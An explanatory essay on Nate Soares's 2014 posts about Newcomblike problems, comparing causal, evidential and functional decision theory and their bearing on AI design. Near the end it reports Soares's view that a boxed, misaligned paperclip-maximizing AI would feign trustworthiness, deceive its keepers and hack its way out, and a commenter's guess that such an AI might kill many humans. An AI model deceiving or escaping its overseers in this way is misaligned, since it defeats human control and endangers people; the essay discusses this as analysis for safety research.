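# Nate Soares's "An introduction to Newcomblike problems" and its relevance to AI

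## Newcomb's problem and the two theories it divides

*An introduction to Newcomblike problems* (2014) is an essay on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among possible actions. Nate Soares wrote it for general readers of his blog, Minding Our Way, while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. He describes Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about making a choice that someone else has already predicted, and argues that causal decision theory, which he calls the academic standard, gets it wrong. He calls a situation "Newcomblike" when another agent knows something, even imperfectly, about how you decide, and acts on it.

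The essay is the second of three, between *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (2014) and *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014). Soares also posted all three on LessWrong, a forum whose members had argued about decision theory for years. The second and third are dated 20 and 24 September 2014 there. In the LessWrong copy of the first post, he said he had planned something short but now expected to need four or five posts. He ends the third by promising another on artificial agents, but the note at the top of each post on his blog describes a set of three. In the LessWrong copy of the second post, he warned that most readers there would find it review, and one of them agreed.

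Soares's stated motive throughout is AI. He writes that anyone who wants to build an AI needs to know which decision algorithms perform well, and that if the existing theories are broken, it would be better to find out early. He made the same case in a talk at Purdue University, *Why Ain't You Rich?*, on 18 September 2014, two days before the second post appeared on LessWrong. The abstract MIRI published beforehand criticizes modern decision theories because they lose systematically in many games, and because a self-improving machine that started with one would tend to replace it with something else, though nobody yet knew what.

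### The game

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In Soares's version, the predictor is an alien, Ω (Omega), that watches a person for a while, predicts what they will do in the coming game, and then presents two boxes. A transparent blue box holds $1,000. An opaque red box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the red box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Ω says that it put the million in the red box only if it predicted one-boxing, and that it has already made its choice. It then walks away. Ω has played this game thousands of times and has never been wrong.

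Soares closes a few loopholes. The blue box vanishes if you leave it behind, and if you have a friend take it for you, the red box contains hornets. In Newcomb's original version, according to LessWrong's *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who tries to decide by coin flip. Nozick's predictor is a little weaker than Ω. The chooser has enormous confidence in it and thinks its forecast is almost certainly right, but isn't certain.

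| | Ω foresaw one-boxing | Ω foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the red box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But an accurate predictor puts nearly everyone in the top left or bottom right cell, and between those two cells, one-boxing pays $999,000 more. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* gives the arguments roughly as most people first think of them. The case for one-boxing is that people who take one box tend to end up rich, and it is better to be rich than poor. Two-boxers reply that the opaque box is already full or empty and nothing you do now can change that, so it would be irrational to leave $1,000 behind.

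The argument for taking both boxes appeals to dominance. One action dominates another if it is better whatever the state of the world. According to a Cambridge University Press *Preface to this edition* (2016), Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between the dominance principle and Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the best known at the time. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent averages the possible payoffs of an act, weighting each by how likely it is given that the agent performs the act. Both principles had seemed like common sense, but they lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem.

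### Choosing by news and choosing by effects

Jeffrey's rule is the core of what philosophers now call evidential decision theory (EDT). Someone following the rule considers what they would believe about the world if they learned that they had taken each action, and chooses the action that would be the best news. The value of an action *a* is the sum, over the possible states *s* of the world, of P(*s* given *a*) times the payoff of *a* in *s*. Part of EDT's appeal is that it doesn't use causal notions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that it would be pleasant to keep such notions out of a model of rational choice altogether.

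Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to pick the action whose causal effects are best in expectation. The probabilities used to calculate this expectation depend on the action, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* specifies that the dependence is "causal rather than merely evidential". If the action doesn't influence a state, the CDT agent assigns that state the same probability under every option, even if the action is strong evidence about it.

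Soares introduces CDT with an example in which it is plainly the sensible theory. Suppose experiments have confirmed the skill of a fortune teller who reads palms, and nine in ten people with a good fortune go on to do well. Paying a surgeon to give you a better palm still wouldn't help, because the palm only carries information about your destiny and has no control over it (Soares grants that one ought to check this first). Somebody who reasoned straight from the statistic would pay for the surgery.

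To turn this into a calculation he draws a causal graph, a diagram in which each node stands for some feature of the situation and arrows run from causes to effects. There are four nodes here:

- Surgery? is the agent's choice, yes or no.
- Destiny is good or bad, with even odds.
- Fortune is always good after surgery, and otherwise matches Destiny.
- The payoff is $100 with a good destiny and $10 with a bad one, less $10 if the agent had surgery.

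A CDT agent evaluates each available action by intervening on the graph. It replaces the choice node with a constant, such as "always yes", which cuts the node off from whatever would normally determine it and leaves everything that is not downstream unchanged. Then it calculates the expected payoff. Under "yes" the agent gets $90 or $0 with equal probability, which averages $45. Under "no" it gets $100 or $10, which averages $55. The agent declines the surgery because having it averages $10 less, which is the surgeon's fee. Someone who applied the nine-in-ten figure to a surgically altered palm would instead have valued the operation at 0.9 × $90, or $81, and paid for it.

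A careful EDT agent also declines the surgery. It conditions on *having the surgery*, not on having a good palm, and in Soares's graph nothing links the decision to have surgery with destiny. The probability of a good destiny is therefore 50% either way, and EDT gives the same $45 and $55. The result can change if people with good destinies are also, for some reason, more drawn to palm surgery. On these payoffs, an EDT agent would pay for the operation as soon as a good destiny was about 11 percentage points more common among those who had it than among those who did not (a $10 fee against a $90 difference in destiny), even though the operation still did not improve anyone's destiny. Causal decision theorists regard such choices as mistakes, and this is much of the reason for including causes in the theory.

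### Both theories at the boxes

Newcomb's problem contains that kind of link. In Soares's graph of the problem, one node represents you yesterday, when Ω observed you. Arrows run from that node to Ω's decision and to you today. The payoff depends on Ω's decision and on what you do today, but no arrow runs from your choice today to the contents of the red box.

Let p be the probability that the red box is full. A CDT agent holds p fixed when it compares its choices, so it expects $1,000,000p from one-boxing and $1,000,000p + $1,000 from two-boxing. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the agent takes both boxes. A CDT agent that knows its own habits and trusts the predictor may be quite sure that the red box is empty, and it will still take both boxes, expecting to get $1,000.

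An EDT agent does let the probability move with the choice. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, and assume it is equally good at spotting one-boxers and two-boxers. Given that the agent takes one box, the box is full with probability R. Given that it takes both, the box is full only if the predictor has slipped up, with probability 1 − R. The expected payoffs are:

- one box: $1,000,000R
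- both boxes: $1,000,000(1 − R) + $1,000, which is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000R

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000R is greater than 1,001,000, or R is greater than 0.5005. A predictor no better than a coin flip would leave two-boxing ahead by $1,000, but one that was right 51% of the time would put one-boxing ahead, at $510,000 to $491,000. At 99% accuracy, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. The alien's flawless accuracy therefore mainly makes the problem vivid, and even Nozick's "almost certainly" is far more than an EDT agent needs to favor one-boxing. The threshold is low because the visible prize is so much smaller than the hidden one. With $900,000 in the blue box, R would have to be above 0.95.

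R does not appear in the CDT calculation, so no improvement in the predictor's record would change CDT's verdict. This disagreement did much to define the two theories. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, philosophers first developed CDT to justify taking both boxes, and EDT got its name in an attempt to make sense of the opposite intuition.

### Playing against a copy

Soares starts his series with the token trade, a game that has no predictor. This avoids the possible objection that a mind-reading alien is a poor basis for rejecting a theory of rational choice. The token trade is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two players who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. One player sits in a red room with a green token, and the other sits in a green room with a red token. Without communicating, each decides whether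 to keep the token or give it to the other player. A token is worth $200 to the player whose room it matches and $100 to the other. Each cell gives your winnings first and the other player's second.

| | They give | They keep |
|---|---|---|
| You give | $200, $200 | $0, $300 |
| You keep | $300, $0 | $100, $100 |

Let p be the probability that the other player gives. For a CDT agent, giving is worth $200p and keeping is worth $300p + $100(1 − p), which simplifies to $200p + $100. Keeping is better by $100 whatever p is, so it dominates, just as two-boxing did. Two CDT agents will therefore leave with $100 each when they could have had $200. Soares finds this unsatisfactory but doesn't base his argument on it. He says you should keep your token against an opponent who uses CDT, because you certainly won't get theirs.

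His case rests on the mirror token trade, in which the other player is an exact copy of you. The two rooms are different colours, which might lead the copies to act differently, so to rule this out he replaces the person with a deterministic computer program that can't tell red from green. Both copies must then make the same move, which makes the $300 and $0 outcomes impossible. Each gets $200 if they give their tokens or $100 if they keep them. An EDT agent gives, because learning that it has given also means learning that its copy has. A CDT agent intervenes on its own choice and treats the copy's choice as having some fixed probability p. It does the same calculation as before and keeps its token. Its copy does the same, so they get $100 each.

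As with the boxes, the copying need not be perfect. If the two players match with probability R, whichever move you make, an EDT agent values giving at $200R and keeping at $100R + $300(1 − R), so it gives whenever R is above 0.75. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the first post proposes a wager with imperfect copying. For a $110 fee, you can submit a program that outputs either "give" or "keep". It plays the token trade against itself with 95% probability and against a program that always keeps with 5% probability. A program that gives earns $190 on average and one that keeps earns $100, so the fee is worth paying only if you would submit one that gives. A causal decision theorist can do that too, because a single submission causes both copies' moves. The two camps disagree about what a copy should choose once it exists, when it can no longer affect what the other one does.

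The resemblance between the two puzzles does not depend on how Soares presents them. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) had already restated the prisoners' choice using Newcomb's sums. Each prisoner can take a transparent box containing $1,000. A prisoner who declines gets no reward for declining, but the partner receives an opaque box containing $1,000,000. Your partner alone decides whether you get the million, and you cannot influence that choice, so taking the thousand leaves you $1,000 better off either way. If your partner thinks very much as you do, your partner's choice plays the same role as Ω's forecast. The threshold for an EDT agent is again 0.5005, but here it applies to the chance that two similar people in the same position make the same choice.

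Lewis thought that taking the thousand was rational, but acknowledged that this was controversial. Soares thinks it "seems insane" to withhold your token from your own copy, and traces the error to the assumption that an action is independent of everything it does not cause. Defenders of CDT answer that the agent has reasoned correctly and that a game can be set up to pay people for being irrational.

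## Soares's case against causal decision theory

Soares accepts that some games are rigged. In his example, every player submits a program that outputs "green" or "blue", and he pays $10 to everyone whose program outputs the opposite of yours. You can't win this game, though many others can. He says Newcomb's problem is different because Ω withholds the million from anyone who takes two boxes, whatever their reasons, and anyone can win by taking one. If causal decision theorists want to reserve the word "reasonable" for two-boxing, he concedes the word and asks how someone who just wants to succeed should decide.

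### The faulty counterfactual

The argument so far shows only that CDT does badly. Soares also thinks the reasoning for two-boxing fails at a specific step, the claim that two-boxing is better "no matter what" the probability that the red box is full.

A CDT agent is right that nothing it does now can affect what is in the box. But when it intervenes on its own choice, it assigns the same probability p to the box being full under "always one-box" as under "always two-box". Ω decided whether to fill the box by studying the agent's algorithm, so if the agent had been running a one-boxing algorithm, Ω would have put the million in. The agent instead imagines changing its algorithm while Ω's prediction stays the same, which Soares calls "a bad counterfactual". As a result, it treats what it can't affect as independent of what it does.

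The mirror token trade has the same causal graph, with the copy's move in place of Ω's forecast, and Soares thinks CDT makes the same error there. He calls the two moves logically connected, meaning that they have to agree even though neither causes the other. He thinks CDT can go wrong whenever an action is connected in this way to something else in the situation. He is not particular about how people reach the better answer. They might ask what they would like to have committed themselves to, or suppose that Ω predicts by simulating them and that they can't tell whether they are the simulated person or the real one.

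Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares make the same objection in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), using a predictor that is never wrong. If you stop a CDT agent as it leaves with its $1,000 and ask what would have happened if it had taken one box, it will say that it would have left with nothing, because the red box was empty. But then the predictor, which is never wrong, would have made a mistake.

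They also use an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death predicts people perfectly and will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000. A CDT agent in his place knows that Death will be wherever it goes. But when it weighs its options, it treats Death's location as independent of its own, so at least one city always seems to offer an even chance of survival or better. Suppose someone offers to sell the agent, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide would give it a real 50% chance of living, but the agent declines because it calculates that its odds are already at least that good. This failure is harder to blame on a predictor who rewards irrationality, because the agent is turning down something useful that it could buy.

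### Newcomblike problems among people

In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares argues that the difficulty arises when information about your decision leaks through a channel you don't control and other people act on it. The information only has to correlate with what you eventually do, so that you would have leaked something different if you were going to act differently. Few of us will ever meet Ω or play games against an exact copy, but Soares argues that perfect mind-readers only make the difficulty easy to see.

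People constantly leak information about how they make decisions. Others form first impressions of them almost at once, perhaps even from a still photograph, and read facial expressions that are hard to suppress. People also rely on reputation, and like to get to know someone before hiring them or sharing a flat. When Soares worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, and he tailored his pitch to what he thought would appeal to each. By his definition, this put the team leads in Newcomblike situations. He concludes that problems without leaked knowledge are the special cases.

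Soares's worked example is a job interview. Whether the candidate seems confident or shy on arrival determines the interviewer's attitude. The candidate then acts either boldly or timidly.

| | Confident demeanor | Shy demeanor |
|---|---|---|
| Act boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
| Act timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

The job is worth $100,000, and being laughed at costs $10. Timidity and boldness are worth the same if the candidate made a confident first impression, and timidity is worth $10 more if the candidate came across as shy. Timidity therefore dominates boldness, though more weakly than two-boxing dominates one-boxing. Once the interview has started, a CDT candidate can no longer change the first impression. If q is the probability that it was a confident one, boldness is worth $100,000q − $10(1 − q) and timidity is worth $100,000q, so the candidate acts timidly.

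But Soares stipulates that people who know they will be timid look shy, and people who know they will be bold look confident. So the candidate who reasons by dominance gets nothing, while one who had resolved to be bold gets the job. Even a very weak link between demeanor and behavior would be enough for this to matter. If they matched with probability R, bold candidates would do better on average for any R above about 0.500025, since being bold risks only $10. Soares grants that a CDT agent who saw the interview coming would commit to being bold. But to keep that commitment during the interview, it would have to use something other than causal reasoning.

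He also concedes that many Newcomblike situations give CDT no trouble. Often other people use what they know about how you decide, but this doesn't change your payoffs enough to matter. Often there doesn't seem to be a decision to make, as when a colleague tailors a proposal to your tastes and you never wonder what you would have heard if your tastes had been different. When there is a decision, people usually manage well because they value honor, fairness and being nice, which changes how much each option is worth to them. Soares acknowledges the common view that these habits developed through repeated dealings in small tribes, and that CDT may handle repeated dealings well enough, though he somewhat disagrees.

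Calling Newcomblike problems the "norm" therefore establishes less than it first seems to. Other people plausibly do know something about how we decide nearly all the time, but Soares doesn't estimate how often a CDT agent would lose money or opportunities because of it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni doubts that most of the everyday examples are Newcomblike, once one allows for information that screens off the supposed link.

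### An AI and its programmers

At the end of the third post, Soares promised a sequel about artificial agents, which lack our social instincts. As in his Purdue talk, he expected such agents to abandon CDT, but he added that rewriting themselves would not remove all of CDT's flaws. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical report that MIRI published the same year, gives the full argument.

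They want a theory of good decisions because they don't think testing is enough. Their example is an evolutionary algorithm that would have produced an oscillating circuit on a simulated circuit board. On real hardware, it instead turned the tracks of its own board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. An AI more capable than its designers could likewise end up in situations they had neither tested nor imagined.

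In one such situation, which involves no alien, an AI faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. These are the token trade's payoffs divided by 100, and a CDT agent defects for the same reason it keeps its token.

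Soares and Fallenstein don't work out what the AI gives up, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict that the AI will. Then its average payoffs are:

- cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

The supposition is essential because if the programmers were going to defect regardless of their prediction, the AI would gain nothing by cooperating, however well they understood it.

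### Why the AI would not repair itself

Soares and Fallenstein think a capable machine would notice this weakness and fix it, up to a point. They imagine a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time 1. It is copied at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other at time 4. At time 1 the agent can see that a rewrite would make both future copies cooperate and raise its payoff from 1 to 2, so it stops using CDT. But if it misses that opportunity, each copy will refuse the same rewrite at time 3, because it believes it can't influence the other copy, even though both reason identically and will reach the same conclusion.

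A CDT agent's preferences are the same at both times, but it constructs its counterfactuals from a different moment. Left to itself, it would turn into an agent that always does what would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals at the moment of the change. This successor does well in Newcomblike problems that begin after the change and badly in any that had already begun.

Somebody could exploit that, as in a case called retro blackmail. An AI has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher, known for honesty and for skill at predicting AI systems, has obtained its original source code. The researcher also has a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the AI paid $100 million to deactivate it. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the AI would pay. The AI knows all this and can rewrite itself after the researcher gets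 the code but before the researcher decides.

The agent should rewrite itself to refuse to pay. The researcher could tell from the original code that the agent would do this, and so would not release the virus. But a CDT agent reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on the old code, so no rewrite can change it now. If the researcher has predicted refusal, no virus is coming and the rewrite is pointless. If the researcher has predicted payment, the virus is coming anyway and the rewrite turns a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. So the agent leaves its code unchanged, the researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent pays. On one way of drawing the causal graph, it would even give up $49 million to avoid the improvement.

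A CDT agent never sees a reason to protect itself, even at the start, because its original code already exists as soon as the agent does. Whoever writes the first version has to build in the protection. The example assumes that someone could predict a complex system from its code, including how it would rewrite itself, and the argument's practical importance depends on whether that is possible.

Soares and Fallenstein also reject EDT as a replacement, although it takes one box and cooperates with copies, because it pays another blackmailer. In their example, an AI believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the AI perfectly, sends it a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. The letter explains all of this.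 An EDT agent pays because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, but the payment has no effect on whether there is one. An agent that pays will receive the letter 99.6% of the time and end up, on average, $99.6 million worse off than one that refuses.

### Functional decision theory

The remedy that Soares later proposed with Yudkowsky is functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The method is still intervention on a graph, as in CDT, but at a different node. CDT has the agent set its physical act. FDT has it set the output of its decision procedure, and the change then carries through to everything that depends on that output, including a twin's move or a predictor's forecast. If V is the payoff, P the agent's probabilities and G its graph, then in a problem with nothing to observe beforehand the theories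 choose the action *a* that maximizes:

- EDT: the expectation of V given that act = *a*
- CDT: the expectation of V given do(act = *a*)
- FDT: the expectation of V given do(FDT(P, G) = *a*)

Here "do" stands for an intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the kind of dependence they mean with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one screen can be fairly sure the other shows it too. If both calculators happened to be pink, buying a green one instead would not have changed the other's color. An FDT agent preserves links like the shared sum but ignores links like the shared color. It therefore takes one box and cooperates with its twin, but it doesn't pay to avoid hearing about a scandal.

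FDT also refuses to pay the blackmailer in the virus case. In a smaller version of that case, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage, and FDT recommends refusing as long as the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment is below 0.1%. FDT makes a stranger recommendation in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor puts in the million only if it foresees that you will leave the $1,000 even after seeing both boxes full. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by arguing that agents inclined to take both boxes would almost never find the second one full. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critic of their paper replies that taking both is the rational choice there, even though people who leave the $1,000 usually end up richer.

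Soares wrote to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2022 that he did not think he personally could control the past, though his argument can sound like a claim that he can. He distinguishes a person from the person's decision algorithm, which is much smaller and may be running in many places. A predictor weaker than Ω might have no idea what you would draw on a whiteboard but still easily tell whether you would one-box, because it has reproduced the reasoning that settles that choice without your memories or mood. Two players could therefore cooperate without being copies of each other, and without either controlling the other, as long as the same reasoning decides for both.

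FDT's inventors admit that the theory is incomplete, and one missing part is a way to tell when two agents share an algorithm. Logic fixes a decision procedure's output once its inputs are given, just as it fixes the sum of 6288 and 1048 at 7336. An FDT agent that is going to one-box has to ask what would happen if its procedure output "two-box", which amounts to asking what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. Nobody has a full theory of these logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its output, and they call working out such a graph from observation perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They are somewhat reassured that mathematicians can reason well about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

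Soares and Fallenstein had already shown how an attempt to formalize logical counterfactuals can fail. They considered an algorithm that searches for proofs of statements such as "if this program picks the middle option, it gets the top payoff". Suppose the program always picks the worst of three options. One can then prove that it doesn't pick the middle one, and in standard logic anything follows from a false premise. The statement about the top payoff is therefore provable, and the search may recommend the middle option over a better one. In the examples where FDT does well, a person has drawn the right arrows in the graph beforehand, which accounts for some of its success. Five years after the FDT paper, Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, still listed logical counterfactuals among the missing pieces.

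### Bargaining with a misaligned AI

Soares wrote that post to correct people who hoped that an AI with a good decision theory would be generous to humans, or at least leave them a few stars. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a common example of an AI with goals nobody intended. It cooperates with its copy because that produces more paperclips. It would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and it would take both of Newcomb's boxes if somebody had filled them without considering what it would do.

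Suppose humans have locked up a paperclip-maximizing AI and offer to release it in return for half the universe. The AI has a reason to keep the bargain only if its release depends on whether it would keep it. Soares imagines people who only partly understand the AI's mind, put the chance that it is honest at 50%, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe beats their other prospects. They would have released a traitor on the same reasoning, and a traitor gets twice as many paperclips. If an AI that stays locked up gets nothing, honesty yields more paperclips in expectation only when the humans can tell honest AIs from traitors more than two-thirds of the time (if R is the probability that they judge correctly, R/2 must exceed 1 − R).

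The programmers in the 2014 paper could have told whether their AI was trustworthy. But Soares now has in mind an AI made of weights that nobody can read, with a strong incentive to look trustworthy. He thinks people who could see through such an AI would know enough about minds to build one that was on their side to begin with. In practice, he expects the AI to hack its way past people long before any bargain. He also doesn't think threats would work, since an agent of this kind ignores them for the same reason it refuses to pay blackmailers.

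Soares is less emphatic about small favors, such as sparing one star system. A star system is a tiny part of what such an AI could reach, so even a very slight chance that its keepers' decision had depended on its honesty might seem reason enough to spare one. Soares replies that a superintelligence could rule out that chance with about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide, and that it has better uses for a star. One commenter agrees with him about large shares of the universe but finds his argument about small favors unconvincing. The commenter thinks it fairly likely that a misaligned AI would devote between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources to what living humans want, though it might still kill a great many of them.

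## The defence of causal decision theory

Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers leave richer, but hold that this shows only that a predictor can reward people for being irrational. David Lewis (1981) and James Joyce (1999) argued that Ω had settled the difference before anyone chose. The one-boxer faced a full box and the two-boxer an empty one, so they never had the same opportunities. The one-boxer made $1,000,000 and could have made $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while the two-boxer made $1,000 and could not have done any better. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) summarizes Joyce's point as follows: taking the contents of the box as fixed, CDT makes the best of the situation and EDT does not.

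Adam Elga satirizes this reply in a dialogue, *Newcomb University*. An expert on causal decision theory shows a visitor some electrical outlets and explains that children, animals and first-year students are safe because they are mostly irrational and don't put their fingers in, while the experts in avoiding shocks do and get shocked.

Soares answers in *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* that Newcomb's problem isn't rigged like his green-and-blue game, because anyone can win it by taking one box. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the causalist reply in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the chooser doesn't control. Yudkowsky and Soares count a dilemma as fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does and would do in it. But the two sides disagree about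 whether the contents of the box depend on what the agent would do, so this definition can't settle the dispute.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

A better test would be a game that CDT agents could decline but choose to play, and lose money at. Newcomb's problem doesn't qualify, since a CDT agent who expects an empty box won't pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed a game that does qualify. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both of them know this.

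Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of holding $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average and he loses 25 cents. An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. A CDT agent reasons that if the seller expected him to take one box, the other is full, and if she expected him to take neither, both are full. The probabilities that the two boxes are full therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one box has a 50% chance or better of being full. He values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. Once he has bought it, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

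She doesn't need to predict well. If she were right only 51% of the time, she could put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer would still value at least one of them at $1.01 or more, and she would pay out about 99 cents on average for each dollar she took in. She can also turn the average loss into a certain one. In the $3 version, she offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

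One causalist reply is that the buyer should toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict how it will land, the buyer gets a full box at least half the time and makes 50 cents or more on average. But ordinary CDT doesn't require the buyer to toss a coin, and a seller who could see that the buyer was about to toss one might empty both boxes. Some buyers also can't make themselves unpredictable. If the buyer is a deterministic program, anyone who has its source code can work out what it will do.

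Joyce has defended CDT in games of this kind, including the agent's refusal to pay for a coin. J. Dmitri Gallow discusses Joyce's argument in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays. In Gallow's example, you have to drink one of two vials, and somebody who predicts you correctly 60% of the time has poisoned the one she expected you to choose. For a tiny fee, you can let an unpredictable coin choose for you, which would cut the risk from 60% to 50%. CDT tells you not to pay. Joyce says you should deliberate until you think you are equally likely to choose either vial. Each then looks 50% likely to be poisoned, so the coin offers no advantage, and you pick one without weighing outcomes any further.

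Joyce grants that if you had to decide now whether to use the coin or to choose a vial later, you should pay. Gallow, who calls himself a lapsed causal decision theorist, can't see why the two cases should differ. In both, you have yet to choose a vial, and choosing one yourself leads to poison 60% of the time.

A different repair stops the losses in the box-selling game. A buyer who is unsure which probabilities to use can consider several sets of them and judge each box by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. He then declines both boxes, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider their game devastating for orthodox CDT, but they acknowledge this response. The game therefore counts more against the standard way of calculating causal expectations than against two-boxing.

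### What belongs in the graph

Soares traces CDT's failures to a bad counterfactual, in which the agent's choice changes and the forecast stays the same. A commenter on LessWrong replied that CDT was fine and that Soares had drawn the wrong causal graph. The commenter imagined a good psychologist who reads everything you have written about decision theory, fills the boxes and then lets you choose. Your thoughts while choosing can't affect how he filled them. But if he instead watches your face while you decide which button to press, your thoughts do affect his forecast. The graph should then have an arrow from your thoughts to his forecast, which can give an ordinary CDT agent a reason to take one box.

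The commenter dealt with the mirror token trade in the same way. They argued that leaving out an arrow amounts to claiming that two things are independent, and that nobody should claim this about the moves of two perfect copies. They would either draw an arrow from your move to your copy's or intervene on the template that produced you both.

Soares accepted most of this, including that intervening on the right graph gives the right answer. But he said that the line joining two copies does not represent a causal connection, so a graph of only causal connections is the wrong kind. On the token trade, they seem to disagree mainly about what to call CDT. Schwarz makes a similar point about FDT. Many causal decision theorists already define the value of an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. If FDT is only a view about what would happen, it is a special case of their theory rather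 than an alternative.

The psychologist who reads your old writings is a harder case for Soares and is more like Ω, who also finishes observing before the player chooses. Schwarz considers the version with two transparent boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other empty. In ordinary English, if you took only the empty box, you would get an empty box. When a CDT agent gives the same answer in the original problem, Yudkowsky and Soares object that an infallible predictor would then have made a mistake. But a predictor who is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong, and would be wrong in this case.

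Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, graphs Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the decision theory a person follows to the prediction, and calculates how much this disputed arrow matters. Suppose a policy-maker could get everyone to adopt the same theory. With CDT, everyone would collect the extra $1,000, but the predictor might also foresee two-boxing more often than under EDT. If the rate of such predictions rose by more than 0.1 percentage points, the CDT population would end up poorer, because the visible prize is a thousandth of the hidden one.

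A predictor who relied on age, sex and education could not respond to the change, so people who followed CDT would earn more. A predictor who watched eye movements or brain activity probably could respond. But this calculation is about which theory to teach, so a causal decision theorist could accept it, teach people to take one box, and still think that someone standing in front of the boxes should take both.

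### How often such problems arise

The same issue came up in the comments on Soares's third post. He had defined Newcomblike problems by a correlation between what you leak and what you do, and a reader objected that this definition was far too general because it didn't separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. In that problem, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but smokers get cancer more often because a lesion both causes cancer and makes people more likely to smoke. The question is whether someone who enjoys smoking should give it up.

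Nearly everyone says the agent should not quit, since quitting would not remove the lesion. A simple EDT agent quits, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. EDT's defenders usually reply that the agent's desire to smoke already provides this evidence, so smoking would add none.

The reader said that Soares needed signals that would change if the person's disposition changed. The comment quotes his definition without the clause about leaking *different* information if you were going to act differently, but the post now includes it, so Soares apparently added it in response. The clause excludes the lesion, but it makes his claim about everyday life harder to establish. A nervous expression may well depend on what you are about to do, but a guess based on your age or schooling probably doesn't.

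Gallow explains that José Luis Bermúdez sets a stricter test, counting a choice as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. Bermúdez thinks they agree in realistic cases, because you can usually find out what there is to know about the prediction before you act, and then your act tells you nothing new. Gallow found this surprising at first, because elections seem to be an exception. Going to the polls is evidence that people like you are going too, though your own vote is very unlikely to change the result. In the abstract *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, Briggs also argues that cases of disagreement are rare, and adds that one can often deal with them by changing another part of the problem's description.

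Whether Soares's job interview counts as a Newcomb problem depends on the definition. If the candidate can already tell that he came across as shy, being bold would cost him $10 and gain him nothing, so an EDT agent would be just as timid as a CDT agent. By Bermúdez's test, this isn't a Newcomb problem. But a candidate who had resolved beforehand to be bold would still have got the job. Soares could therefore be right that dispositions often affect how other people treat us, even if EDT and CDT almost never disagree in practice.

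### Prediction by category and by simulation

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, defends two-boxing in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He also thinks that someone with enough money and few scruples could stage a genuine Newcomb problem today. The predictor would sort people into groups by traits such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they had taken a philosophy course. It would learn how each group chose by first running sham games with people who believed they were playing the real one.

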